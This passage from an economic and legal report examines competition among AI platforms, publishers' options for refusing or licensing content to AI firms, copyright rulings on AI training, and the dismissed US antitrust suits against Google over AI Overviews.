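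From 2010 to 2018, US industries in which job advertisements shifted more towards AI skills also became more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues found almost no such relationship from 2019 to 2025. This change fits their theory, though job advertisements are an indirect measure of which firms use AI.

### When several platforms run the same model

Competition between platforms doesn't guarantee competition between the models they use. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which developers supply models, each platform picks one, and users go to the platform that gives them the best results. A platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts multiplied by the quality they receive.

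In one of their examples, half the users are of type A and half of type B. The two available models have these quality scores:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If two platforms choose different models, the one with model 1 attracts the type A users and earns 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The other attracts the type B users and earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If the first platform switched to model 2, the two would split all the users and earn 0.4125 each, so it keeps model 1. Model 1 stays in use despite its much lower average because it's the best model for half the users. Type A users get 0.90 and type B users get 0.80, so the average across all users is 0.85.

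Wei and colleagues show that adding a third model can leave users worse off. In an example with numbers chosen here for illustration, model 3 scores 0.92 for type A users and 0.76 for type B users. The platform with model 1 would lose its type A users to model 3, so it switches to that model. The other platform then earns 0.40 with model 2 but could earn 0.42 by sharing the market with model 3, so it switches too. Average quality falls from 0.85 to 0.84. It would be 0.86 if one platform kept model 2, but neither has a reason to.

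Platforms also converge on the same model when one type of user dominates. Suppose a model leads by 0.10 among the main group, and no rival differs from it by more than 0.05 among everyone else. If the main group makes up at least half of users, it is a stable outcome for all platforms to choose that model. If the difference among other users could reach 0.10, that outcome is guaranteed to be stable only when the main group makes up at least two thirds of users.

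Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with image generators they had adapted to different subjects. When three platforms chose from a growing set of models, distinctive new models increased diversity, but a strong model similar to the existing leader reduced it. Adding platforms generally helped users, though users never got the best possible result.

The model leaves out prices and default settings, and it assumes that users can recognise quality and switch freely. Convergence on one AI model can therefore happen without lock-in. An even split of users between platforms can hide their reliance on a single supplier, as it can when assistants share a search index.

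Siri and Gemini come fairly close to this case. An iPhone owner who checks Siri's answer against Gemini's is comparing two services with models derived from Google's work. The services may still give different answers, because Apple trains and runs its own versions. But both could make some of the same errors, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between independently developed models.

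### Whether these markets are contestable

A market is contestable if the threat from new competitors keeps the leader from exploiting its position. ICLE thinks the market for AI assistants is contestable. It cites steady investment in new firms, the success of OpenAI and Anthropic against much larger companies, and ChatGPT's fall from 86% to about 65% of chatbot traffic by January 2026. On this view, restricting how Google or Meta integrates AI into its products could protect ChatGPT from competition.

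Cooper and Arnao expect control of distribution to matter more. They focus on search, where Google's payments for default placement have helped keep rivals small, and see the Apple deal as a sign that the pattern is spreading. Italy's competition authority has a similar concern about Meta, which put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp. The authority worries that WhatsApp's users will give Meta AI both an audience and training data, each reinforcing the other.

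ICLE replies that Meta AI had less than 1% of chatbot traffic in January 2026, even though it is built into WhatsApp. That figure probably leaves out much of its use, since people can use it inside WhatsApp without visiting a chatbot website. In Pew's survey, more than twice as many American adults had used Meta AI as Claude. Even so, WhatsApp's large audience hasn't made Meta AI a leading assistant, so wide distribution doesn't seem to be enough to make up for a weaker product.

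ChatGPT's decline is also limited evidence for ICLE's view, because ChatGPT still leads and most of the share it lost went to Google, the company with the strongest distribution. Claude's growth is better evidence that the market is contestable, because Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine through which to promote it. But Anthropic's spending shows that challenging the leaders is expensive, and a market is only partly contestable if few firms can afford to enter it.

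If distribution drives Gemini's growth, Gemini should gain users mainly among people who use Android or Chrome, and keep them even when a competitor has a clearly better model. If quality drives its growth, Gemini should also gain users on devices where people have to seek it out, and lose users everywhere when its model falls behind.

The new Siri allows a cleaner test. Researchers could compare ChatGPT use among iPhone owners before and after they get iOS 27 with use among Android owners over the same months. A sharp drop on iPhones alone would support Cooper and Arnao's view, particularly if those users rated ChatGPT's answers as better than Siri's. If iPhone owners kept using ChatGPT as often as before, ICLE would have stronger evidence than it has now.

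## Bargaining, licences and copyright between publishers and AI platforms

Any leading AI platform needs fresh reporting to answer questions about recent events. Publishers keep supplying it, mostly without payment, even though the answers reduce visits to their sites. Until 2026, they could keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. Google has since removed that penalty, but hardly any publishers seem to have opted out. One likely reason is that a publisher that opts out on its own loses its links in the Overviews, while Google keeps writing answers from its competitors' pages.

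### What it costs to refuse

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy. A newspaper that wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data adds a rule naming OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The rule is only a request, but network companies such as Cloudflare can enforce it by blocking the crawler. Neither the rule nor the block affects the newspaper's place in Google's search results.

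Refusing Google was harder because Googlebot serves both search and AI Overviews. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, compares the ways a site can refuse:

| Method | Available from | Keeps the site out of AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot or forbid indexing | Always | Yes | Pages disappear or lose their description |
| Forbid text snippets | Always | Yes | Listings lose their description |
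| Block Google-Extended | September 2023 | No | None |
| Use the new AI setting | 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Losing the description hurts publishers. In a 2019 Google experiment cited by the CMA, a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Publishers can use Google-Extended without losing this traffic, but it covers different uses of their content. It withholds a site's pages from the training of future Gemini models and from grounding in the Gemini app, according to Erickson's *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*.

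On 3 June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to offer site owners a setting to opt out of its AI search features, and Google announced one the same day. Some British site owners could use it from 17 June, and Google opened it to all websites worldwide on 31 August. A single switch removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. An owner can apply it to a whole domain, a subdomain or one directory, but not yet to a single page. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes that Google includes every site by default. A site that opts out gets no visits from these features, but Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that the choice won't affect the site's ranking elsewhere in search.

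Publishers have to trust Google to honour the setting, since Googlebot still copies their pages. In *Google’s AI advantage*, Cloudflare calls for Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, which would let publishers block the AI crawler themselves. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this because it sells a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access.

### How few sites left

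Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in ordinary search results but no longer appeared as sources in AI Overviews. The study covers about 22,000 sites that block at least one AI crawler and 180,000 that block none. The first group has the clearest record of refusing AI.

After the first week, AI Overviews still cited at least 99.5% of the sites in each group for which Liu had full records. By mid-November, the share of sites that ranked well without a citation had not risen. The citation rate for sites that block Google-Extended rose by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 43%, relative to non-blockers on the same results pages. That gain probably means little, because these sites were already gaining before the setting became available. Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google over the lack of a choice, appeared as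 often as before.

The study could miss a site that withdrew only one section, and eleven weeks is a short time for a large publisher to decide to withdraw. Blocking an AI crawler is also an imperfect sign that a site wants to leave AI Overviews, because nearly two thirds of the sites that block Google-Extended do so through a Cloudflare feature that blocks a list of crawlers with one click.

Some publishers may be waiting for better information. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported in June that Google was withholding the data publishers would need to judge the risk of opting out. The reports that Google announced with the opt-out setting show how often a site's pages appear in AI answers and in which countries, but Google did not mention clicks in the announcement.

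### Why leaving alone doesn't pay

Suppose several newspapers cover the same council meeting, and each would get 100 visits from Google if there were no AI summary. The following numbers are invented:

- every paper refuses, so Google can't write a summary: 100 visits each
- every paper takes part: 62 visits each, of which 2 come from links in the summary
- one paper refuses alone: 60 visits for that paper

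The paper that refuses alone loses two visits because the summary still appears, written from the other papers' reports and without a link to the refusing paper's. Each paper therefore does better by staying, although all of them would have 38 more visits if they left together.

This also weakens the newspapers' position in negotiations, because Google has no need to pay a newspaper that would lose visits by leaving. If the newspapers could act together, each could demand compensation for 38 lost visits.

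A joint refusal may not last if one paper can gain by breaking it. Suppose Google can write an equally good summary from a single report, and that report gets all the clicks on links. With 10 papers, the links bring 20 visits in total, so a paper that broke the agreement would have 60 + 20 = 80 visits, fewer than the 100 it gets by refusing. With 50 papers, the links bring 100 visits, so it would have 60 + 100 = 160. With more than 20 papers, each one would gain visits by breaking the agreement, so a large group would need a binding contract. That contract could itself break competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to withhold supply.

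The example assumes that links in the summary bring a few visits, that Google pays nothing, and above all that the summary survives one paper's refusal. If there is a probability q that the summary disappears, a paper that refuses alone can expect:

60 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 60 + 40q visits

This exceeds 62 once q is above 5%. A publisher gains by refusing only if it is irreplaceable on more than a few searches, though it doesn't need to be irreplaceable on all of them.

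Few publishers are essential to an AI platform, at least on major stories. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI answers to nearly 2,000 searches about the war between the United States and Iran. On average, 35 publishers had reported each news fact in the answers, and only about one fact in ten came from a single publisher, but nearly half of the comments and pieces of analysis did. The average answer combined more than ten facts or comments, so it could usually lose one and still be useful. A local newspaper is more likely to be the only source of news about its council, and a critic the only source of a particular review.

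Refusing to let Google use its content may not protect a publisher's exclusive reports. In *Opt-Out Remedies Will Not Fix AI Overviews*, Cohen and Davies describe a publisher that refuses and then exposes a politician's wrongdoing after years of work. Its rivals rewrite the story, Google summarises their versions, and the publisher that paid for the investigation gets neither the visits nor the credit. Refusal works better for material that loses its value when rewritten, such as a columnist's opinion or a detailed dataset.

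Publishers could still leave later if AI answers take more of their revenue. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models this choice for publishers whose quality, θ, runs from 0 to 1:

- revenue if open to the crawler: r(1 − e)θ
- revenue if closed: ωθ − κ

Here e is the share of an open publisher's revenue that AI answers take, r and ω are its revenue per unit of quality when open and when closed, and κ is the fixed cost of closing. If r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.2, no publisher leaves until AI answers take 60% of open revenue. At 70%, publishers with quality above 0.67 leave, and at 80%, those with quality above 0.5 leave. The best publishers leave first because they earn enough when closed to cover the fixed cost, so the average quality of the content still open to the AI falls.

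Liu's results fit the early part of this model, in which nobody leaves. They fit the council example equally well, so they can't show whether publishers are close to leaving.

### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Blocking an AI laboratory's crawler may reduce visits to a publisher's site even though it doesn't affect search. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. According to archived copies of robots.txt, 24 of them blocked AI crawlers at some point, starting in mid-2023. Zhao and Berman compared the change in weekly visits at each of these sites with the change at sites that had not yet blocked or never did, using only data from before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

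Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, relative to the comparison sites. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was precise enough to rule out zero effect at the 95% level. Household browsing records, which exclude bot visits, were compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 2% rise.

Zhao and Berman also divided 500 news sites by size:

| Rank by traffic | Estimated change in visits | 95% range |
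|---|---:|---:|
| 1–50 | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| 51–100 | −3% | −13% to +8% |
| 101–500 | +2% | −9% to +14% |

The loss seems to be concentrated among the largest publishers. For the smallest group, the range is too wide to show whether blocking helps, hurts or makes no difference.

Several checks support the main result. Before the blocks, visits to the blocking sites were not falling relative to the others, and 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at about the same time as the block. When Zhao and Berman assigned random dates to the blocks, the average effect was close to zero. But only six of the 30 sites never blocked, so the later comparisons rest on very few sites. The estimate also became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks.

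Zhao and Berman favour the explanation that chatbots less often mentioned the publishers that had blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought to visit them directly. This doesn't easily explain a fall within six weeks if the publishers blocked only training crawlers, because blocking those doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a newspaper. Blocking a crawler that fetches pages for live answers could have a faster effect. In a separate study by Lin (2026), which Liu cites, news sites lost traffic rank after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler.

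A publisher may accept a temporary loss to improve its position in licence negotiations. An AI firm has little reason to pay for pages it can already copy for free.

### Individual deals

Most licences are private contracts between one AI firm and one publisher, and few of the prices are public. Press reports and company statements have given some of them:

- News Corp and OpenAI, 2024: more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services
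- Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., and OpenAI, 2024: at least $16 million a year
- The New York Times and Amazon, 2025: $20 million to $25 million a year
- HarperCollins and a technology company, 2024: $5,000 per book for three years, half of it for the author

Some of these contracts allow training, some allow an assistant to show current articles, and some allow both, so the figures don't establish a market price. As with the entertainment licences, the money goes mainly to companies with large catalogues and well-known names.

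Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in smaller languages are almost entirely absent from this market, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). There are thousands of them, and negotiating a licence with each would often cost an AI firm more than the licence would be worth. They are also less able to threaten a lawsuit.

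A licensing deal doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic for long. Brookings reports that users of AI services at first clicked through to publishers with deals much more often than to others. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI services fell sixfold.

Google pays some publishers too. Erickson says that more than 200 publications take part in Google's paid AI pilot for news, and that the company pays over 5,500 European publications for longer previews in search, including in AI features. An older scheme, Google News Showcase, had distributed at least $1 billion by the time the pilot began, according to Press Gazette. Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 that Google also pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer. Google chooses whom to invite, so publishers outside these programmes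 still supply content for AI Overviews without payment.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't offer publishers search traffic comparable to Google's in exchange for content. As Liu points out, they may have to pay for material that Google gets free.

### Collective licences and marketplaces

A collective licence lets an AI firm use the work of many publishers under one contract. An organisation negotiates the price, collects the money and divides it among its members, as music societies have long done with royalties from radio stations. The RSL Collective, a non-profit launched in September 2025, aims to do this for websites. Members save on negotiation and are harder to replace as a group, but a voluntary organisation can't make an AI firm sign.

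Marketplaces automate the sale of access to content. Cloudflare introduced its pay-per-crawl system in July 2025. Publishers can let a crawler access a page for free, block it or charge it. If they charge, Cloudflare sends the crawler the price and delivers the page only if the crawler agrees to pay. Amazon's cloud business introduced a similar system in 2026. Publishers set the price in both systems, but Mobius and colleagues note that neither helps them work out what a page is worth.

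Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, with partners including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media. The marketplace is meant to pay publishers according to how much value their content delivers in AI products, though the announcement left open how to calculate that value.

Whether publishers charge AI firms per crawl or per use matters for popular pages. A publisher that charges one cent per crawl earns only one cent from a crawl, even if the AI firm stores a copy of the page and uses it in a million answers. Payment per use would rise with the number of answers, but publishers would have to rely on the AI firm's own records.

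Small publishers can join a marketplace more easily than they can negotiate with OpenAI. They still can't realistically charge for Googlebot's access, because they need it to appear in search. Brookings warns of a "double bind", in which the technology companies that reduce publishers' traffic also run the systems publishers use to seek payment. Microsoft, for example, owns both an AI assistant and a marketplace.

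### From an AI answer to a payment

Mobius and colleagues, many of whom work at Microsoft, proposed a way to calculate such payments in October 2026. Their unit is the "block", a single fact or comment that may appear in articles from many publishers. The system works as follows:

1. When a crawler finds an article, a language model divides it into blocks and attaches each comment to the event it concerns.
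2. The system merges blocks that express the same thing and records who published each one and when.
3. When someone asks a question, a search engine finds relevant articles. The AI model receives their blocks instead of the full text, and cites the ones it uses.
4. The system looks up which publishers carried each cited block and divides the payment among them.

The result depends heavily on the rule for dividing the money. Suppose an answer about the hospital ward earns 12p and uses two blocks. A local newspaper first reported the closing date, and three other papers repeated it. A health magazine alone explained what the closure would do to waiting times. Mobius and colleagues compare three rules:

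| Rule | Local newspaper | Each paper that repeated it | Health magazine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Split each block equally | 1.5p | 1.5p | 6p |
| Pay whoever published first | 6p | 0p | 6p |
| Pay for completing the answer | 0.6p | 0.6p | 9.6p |

Under the last rule, an incomplete answer is worth nothing. The money is divided as if the five publishers arrived in random order and whichever one completed the answer was paid. The magazine would arrive first one time in five and complete the answer the rest of the time, so it gets four fifths of the money. Mobius and colleagues don't recommend this rule, partly because it would reward publishers for making their facts hard to match with anyone else's.

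In the Iran data, established news organisations with large reporting staffs would get about 42% of the money under an equal split and 46 to 50% if payment went to the first publisher. Paying the first publisher rewards original reporting, but it leaves more than a third of the contributing publishers with nothing. It also raises the share of the money going to the 50 highest-paid publishers from 50% to 69%.

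These rules work only with a record of everything publishers have reported. In the few articles a search engine retrieves for one answer, 86% of blocks seem to come from only one publisher each, so all three rules give nearly the same result. With the full record, only 27% do. Whoever maintains that record would have considerable power over publishers' income, and publishers would need to be able to check it.

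Publication times are also unreliable. One specialised website rose from 95th place under the equal split to fourth under the first-publisher rule, probably because its articles carried misleadingly early times. Even accurate times only show which outlet published first, and that outlet may not have done the reporting. The test covered a single news story, and the proposal doesn't say how much money should be divided.

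### Copyright rulings on training and summaries

The amount a publisher can charge for a licence depends on what an AI firm may lawfully do without one. Copyright protects the wording and arrangement of an article but not the facts in it. If an article reports that a hospital ward will close, an AI answer that gives only the closing date does not infringe copyright, but a long summary that follows the article's structure and phrasing might.

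In the United States, copying without permission is lawful if it is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Three federal trial court rulings from 2025 on AI training reached different results:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence. Ross had used a legal publisher's summaries of court decisions to build a competing search tool, which didn't generate text. Ross appealed.
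- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. Keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. But the judge thought that training would often be unlawful if AI-generated works flooded the market for the originals.

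Trial court rulings don't bind other judges, and none of these cases concerned a newspaper. News publishers may have a stronger argument about market harm than novelists do, because a summary of an article can replace the article.

The law on summaries is less developed. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed news publishers to pursue a claim that summaries by the AI firm Cohere copied too much of their articles' expression. At that stage the judge had to assume the publishers' factual claims were true, so the ruling means only that such summaries could infringe. In June 2026, Brookings warned that publishers who accept current licence terms as final could give up larger claims that courts had not yet decided.

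A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner must do so in a machine-readable form.

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that the copyright exception for data mining didn't cover this. It also found that the lyrics ChatGPT produced infringed copyright. The decision was open to appeal.

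A week earlier, England's High Court had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The two courts disagreed about what a model contains, but they also had different evidence, since ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests.

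The German ruling helps publishers more when a model repeats their text than when it summarises the text in new words. EU law gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their articles, but that right doesn't cover facts, individual words or very short extracts.

### Whether compulsory payment would shut out small AI firms

Publishers could earn more if the law required AI firms to pay. A European Parliament study cited by Brookings recommends a statutory licence, under which AI firms could use published works without negotiating and a regulator would set the royalties. Brookings suggests letting publishers opt out and make their own deals. Such a system would include small publishers that AI firms now ignore.

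Supporters argue that unpaid use leads people to create less. Liu cites supporting research by Peukert and colleagues (2024), who found that after a photography website included some photographers' images in an AI training data set, those photographers were more likely to leave the site and uploaded less.

The main objection is that only the richest AI firms could afford to pay, so a law meant to protect creators would also protect Google and OpenAI from new competitors. Whether this is right depends largely on the form of the payment. Suppose an assistant needs 20 licences at $50 million a year each, roughly the reported price of the News Corp deal:

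- with 500 million users: $1 billion ÷ 500 million = $2 per user
- with 1 million users: $1 billion ÷ 1 million = $1,000 per user

Anthropic could probably afford this fee, since its computing bill for a single quarter is nearly ten times as large, but a newcomer couldn't. Fixed fees of this kind would keep most small firms out.

If the firms instead paid a tenth of a cent per answer, and each user received 1,000 answers a year, both firms would pay $1 per user each year. The newcomer would owe $1 million rather than $1 billion. A regulator could also exempt the smallest firms at little cost to publishers, because nearly all the money would come from the largest platforms.

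The current system also favours Google over rival AI firms, which increasingly have to buy content that Google mostly gets free. A rule that made Google pay the same rate per answer would remove some of that advantage. Compulsory payment for grounding could therefore help both publishers and smaller AI firms, if the payment rose with use.

The objection is stronger for training, because there is no simple way to count how often a model uses one article among billions. A regulator could charge a percentage of revenue instead, but this would raise little from developers who give their models away. A large fixed fee could stop them from releasing open models.

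Judge Alsup's ruling allows AI companies to train on books they have bought, which is cheaper than licensing them. If an average copy cost $20, a newcomer could buy 500,000 books for $10 million, compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay after using pirated ones. Authors would earn only their usual royalty on one copy of each book, and nothing on second-hand copies. If courts instead required a licence for every work, authors could sell licences as well as copies, but newcomers would have to negotiate with thousands of rights holders before they could train a competitive model.

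## Publishers' monopoly lawsuits in the United States

Some American publishers have tried competition law as well as copyright, arguing that Google uses its monopoly in search to get their work for AI answers without paying. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed three of these lawsuits in 2026, although he had ruled in 2024 that Google maintained that monopoly illegally. Google is appealing the 2024 ruling and gives its reasons in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026).

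The publishers lost because the facts they described did not amount to the violations they alleged. Mehta did not find that AI Overviews are harmless or that publishers deserve no payment.

### What a plaintiff has to show

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law against monopolies. Under Section 2, a plaintiff must show that a firm has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding competitors rather than by offering a better product, so having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large market share together with barriers that keep newcomers out. Section 1 covers agreements that restrain trade, including some forms of tying, in which a seller gives customers access to one product only if they take another.

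A private plaintiff must also show antitrust injury, meaning harm that results from a loss of competition and occurs in the same market. Suppose the bakeries in a town agree to charge more for bread. They sell fewer loaves, so the local flour mill loses business, but only the shoppers have suffered antitrust injury. If the bakeries instead agree to pay less for flour, the mill can sue.

All three cases ended at the first stage, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they describe a plausible violation. The publishers therefore never got to demand Google's internal documents for these cases.

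### Helena World Chronicle

The Helena World Chronicle, a weekly newspaper in Arkansas, sued Google in 2023 together with Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi company with 22 news websites. Dudley (2026) reports in *Publishers lose Google case, for now* that owners of dozens of newspapers joined them. The publishers said that Google supplied 95% of news sites' visits from search engines, and that this allowed it to take their articles for AI without payment.

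Mehta dismissed the case, *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*., in the US District Court for the District of Columbia on 20 March 2026. He found that the publishers had no antitrust injury in the search market. Any harm Google's contracts did to competition was among search engines, while the newspapers lost money as publishers of news, much as a supplier loses money when its customers sell less.

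The newspapers also described themselves as Google's customers, who bought search traffic with their content. Mehta found no facts to support this. The newspapers had alleged no written or oral agreement, and in his view they had simply put their work online in the hope that Google's users would click on it.

A separate claim concerned a market for online news, in which the newspapers said Google had a 66% share. They had taken visits to 215 "news sites", among them Google, YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, and counted every visit, whatever its purpose. Someone who watched an old music video on YouTube therefore counted as a reader of Google's news. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". A rough calculation shows how little the figure can support. If a tenth of the visits to Google and YouTube were for news, and all visits to the other sites were, Google's share would be:

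6.6 ÷ (6.6 + 34) ≈ 16%

The figure of one tenth is invented, and the assumption about the other sites is deliberately extreme, but the newspapers provided no way to determine the correct figure. They had also conceded that it was "relatively easy" to enter the market, which made monopoly power hard to argue even with a better estimate.

The tying claim changed during the case. In their complaint, the newspapers said that Google provided search traffic only if they supplied news for republication and AI training. When Google asked the court to dismiss the case, the newspapers argued instead that Google had tied AI Overviews to its search engine. Mehta rejected both versions. He wrote that tying means forcing a buyer to take a second product, whereas Google was "buying" the news. He also held that the newspapers couldn't rewrite their complaint in a brief, and that the claim about AI Overviews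 failed anyway because they were a feature of search. He reasoned that if they were a separate product, every other kind of result on the page might be one too. He accepted that the Gemini chatbot might well be a separate product, but the newspapers didn't purchase that either.

Mehta also doubted that the arrangement harmed competition. A firm that forces a supplier to sell to it can hurt its rivals if they are left without something they need. But when Google copies an article, Bing and DuckDuckGo can still copy it too.

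Finally, the newspapers challenged Google's purchases of Android (2005), YouTube (2006) and the AI laboratory DeepMind (2014). The law allows four years to claim damages for a merger. The newspapers argued that AI had given Google new uses for these companies, but Mehta held that adding features to an acquired product doesn't restart the four-year period. He wrote that the acquisitions "may very well have been anticompetitive" but that the challenge came 10 to 20 years too late. Private plaintiffs may therefore lose the ability to challenge an acquisition before its importance for AI becomes clear.

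Better lawyering could have avoided some of these defeats, notably the one over the 66% figure. The lack of antitrust injury and Google's role as the buyer are harder to overcome, because they follow from how publishers and search engines deal with each other.

### Chegg and Penske Media

Chegg, the homework-help company, sued Google in February 2025. It said that Google's AI Overviews and featured snippets answered students' questions with material taken from its site, leaving them no reason to visit. Fortune reported that Chegg's shares lost a third of their value around the time of the lawsuit. Penske Media filed a similar case that September. Both companies said they had to let Google use their work for AI or risk losing their place in search.

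The publishers' main theory was coercive reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful firm buys from a supplier only if the supplier also buys from it. For example, a large railway might buy coal only from mines that agree to ship all their coal on its trains. The theory seemed to suit publishers better than tying, because each side gives and receives something. PPC Land reports that Penske also accused Google of tying and of illegally maintaining its search monopoly.

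Google described its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms Penske wanted, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing Chegg's US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025) reports that Google also argued Chegg was neither its customer nor its competitor in search. After the Helena ruling, Chegg and Penske told Mehta that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

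Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He ruled that reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and that the companies had shown only that they expected Google to send them visitors. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

The tying claims failed for related reasons, according to Singh. Mehta saw no traffic that Google could have made conditional on the AI use, because Google doesn't promise publishers any particular number of visits. He again treated search and AI Overviews as one product. The attempted monopolisation claim failed because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, according to an article on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, 久遠 (2026), *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. Mehta did not rule on the companies' state-law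 claims.

His reasoning puts publishers in a difficult position, because the lack of an agreement may itself result from Google's market power. A search engine that had to compete for newspapers might offer them written terms, whereas Google doesn't need to promise anything. But if an expectation were enough to form a contract, almost any website could claim one with Google, and judges would have to decide how many visits each was owed.

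Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The publishers could appeal, normally within 30 days. As of early December 2026, no appeal or amended complaint had been reported in any of the three cases, though the press doesn't cover every court filing.

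### Google as a buyer with two uses for content

Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale Law School, thinks the publishers chose the wrong theory. Singh first made the case in *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews* and developed it with the economist Fiona Scott Morton in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (2025). The argument treats Google as a buyer with monopsony power, and runs roughly as follows:

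1. Google acquires publishers' content and has traditionally paid for it with visits. Few publishers can refuse, because they depend on Google for search traffic.
2. Google uses the content both to build its search index and to train and ground its AI. These are distinct uses. Other AI firms license content for AI alone, and publishers can turn them away without losing search traffic.
3. Google insists on taking both together. A publisher that wants to appear in search must also accept the AI use.
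4. Google therefore pays most publishers nothing for a use that its competitors often pay for.
5. The resulting AI answers also reduce the visits that publishers receive for the search use.

Suppose Google sends a newspaper 62 visits worth 5p each, or £3.10 in total, and another buyer would pay £2 to use the same articles in AI answers. If the newspaper could sell Google the search and AI uses separately at these prices, it would earn £5.10. Google can offer only the visits, worth £3.10, because a newspaper that refuses the AI use gets no visits from Google.

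This theory avoids several of the problems that defeated the three lawsuits. It starts from Mehta's remark that Google was the buyer. It also depends less on whether search and AI Overviews are one product for users, because it separates two uses of what publishers supply. Publishers wouldn't need to show that Google dominates online news. They could also claim antitrust injury more easily, since the lost competition would be among buyers of their own content. In the Helena opinion, Mehta acknowledged that a supplier can sue when buyers form a cartel to push down the price it receives.

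But a court would first have to accept that Google is a buyer. Mehta wrote in the Helena case that Google generally doesn't give websites money or traffic in exchange for crawling them. Singh can answer that a price of zero is what one would expect from a buyer with too much power, but the first premise fails unless another judge accepts that answer.

The next difficulty is that US law generally lets a powerful firm drive a hard bargain. The economist Hal Singer told the US Senate in 2022 that technology platforms had monopsony power over news publishers, but that antitrust law couldn't address it. In his view, platforms underpay publishers because publishers depend on them, and don't need a classic restraint such as a tie-in to do so. Singh identifies Google's refusal to separate the two uses as the restraint. Mehta may not be persuaded, because in the Helena case he cited a leading antitrust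 treatise that describes a similar demand for supplies as "hard bargaining".

A plaintiff would also have to show harm to competition even though rivals can copy the same articles. It could point to the licence fees that OpenAI and others pay for content Google mostly gets free. If those fees made it harder for these companies to compete with Google, the arrangement would hurt Google's rivals as well as publishers. The Helena plaintiffs did not make this argument.

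The setting that lets publishers leave Google's AI search features has weakened the third premise. The Helena plaintiffs asked the court for a similar right and lost. Google offered it worldwide five months later, after the British regulator's order. A lawsuit could still seek damages for earlier years. For the future, publishers would need to show that the new setting doesn't fully separate the two uses, for example because it leaves some AI training outside their control.

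It is also uncertain how much publishers would earn if they could sell the AI use separately. Singer argued that in a competitive market, payments would approach the advertising revenue that each publisher's content adds for a platform. Suppose an answer about the hospital ward's closure earns Google 10p with local reporting and 6p without it. If only one newspaper covered the closure, its reporting adds 4p. If four newspapers reported the same facts, Google could drop any one of them without losing revenue, so each adds nothing on its own, although together they add 4p. Ending Google's monopsony power would then help publishers with exclusive material much more than those covering the same stories as everyone else.

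Singh wants the government to bring the case, since the antitrust agencies are better equipped for a new claim on this scale. They also wouldn't have to show antitrust injury of their own. They would still have to prove that Google buys the content and that its terms harm competition.

### ICLE's case for leaving payment to copyright

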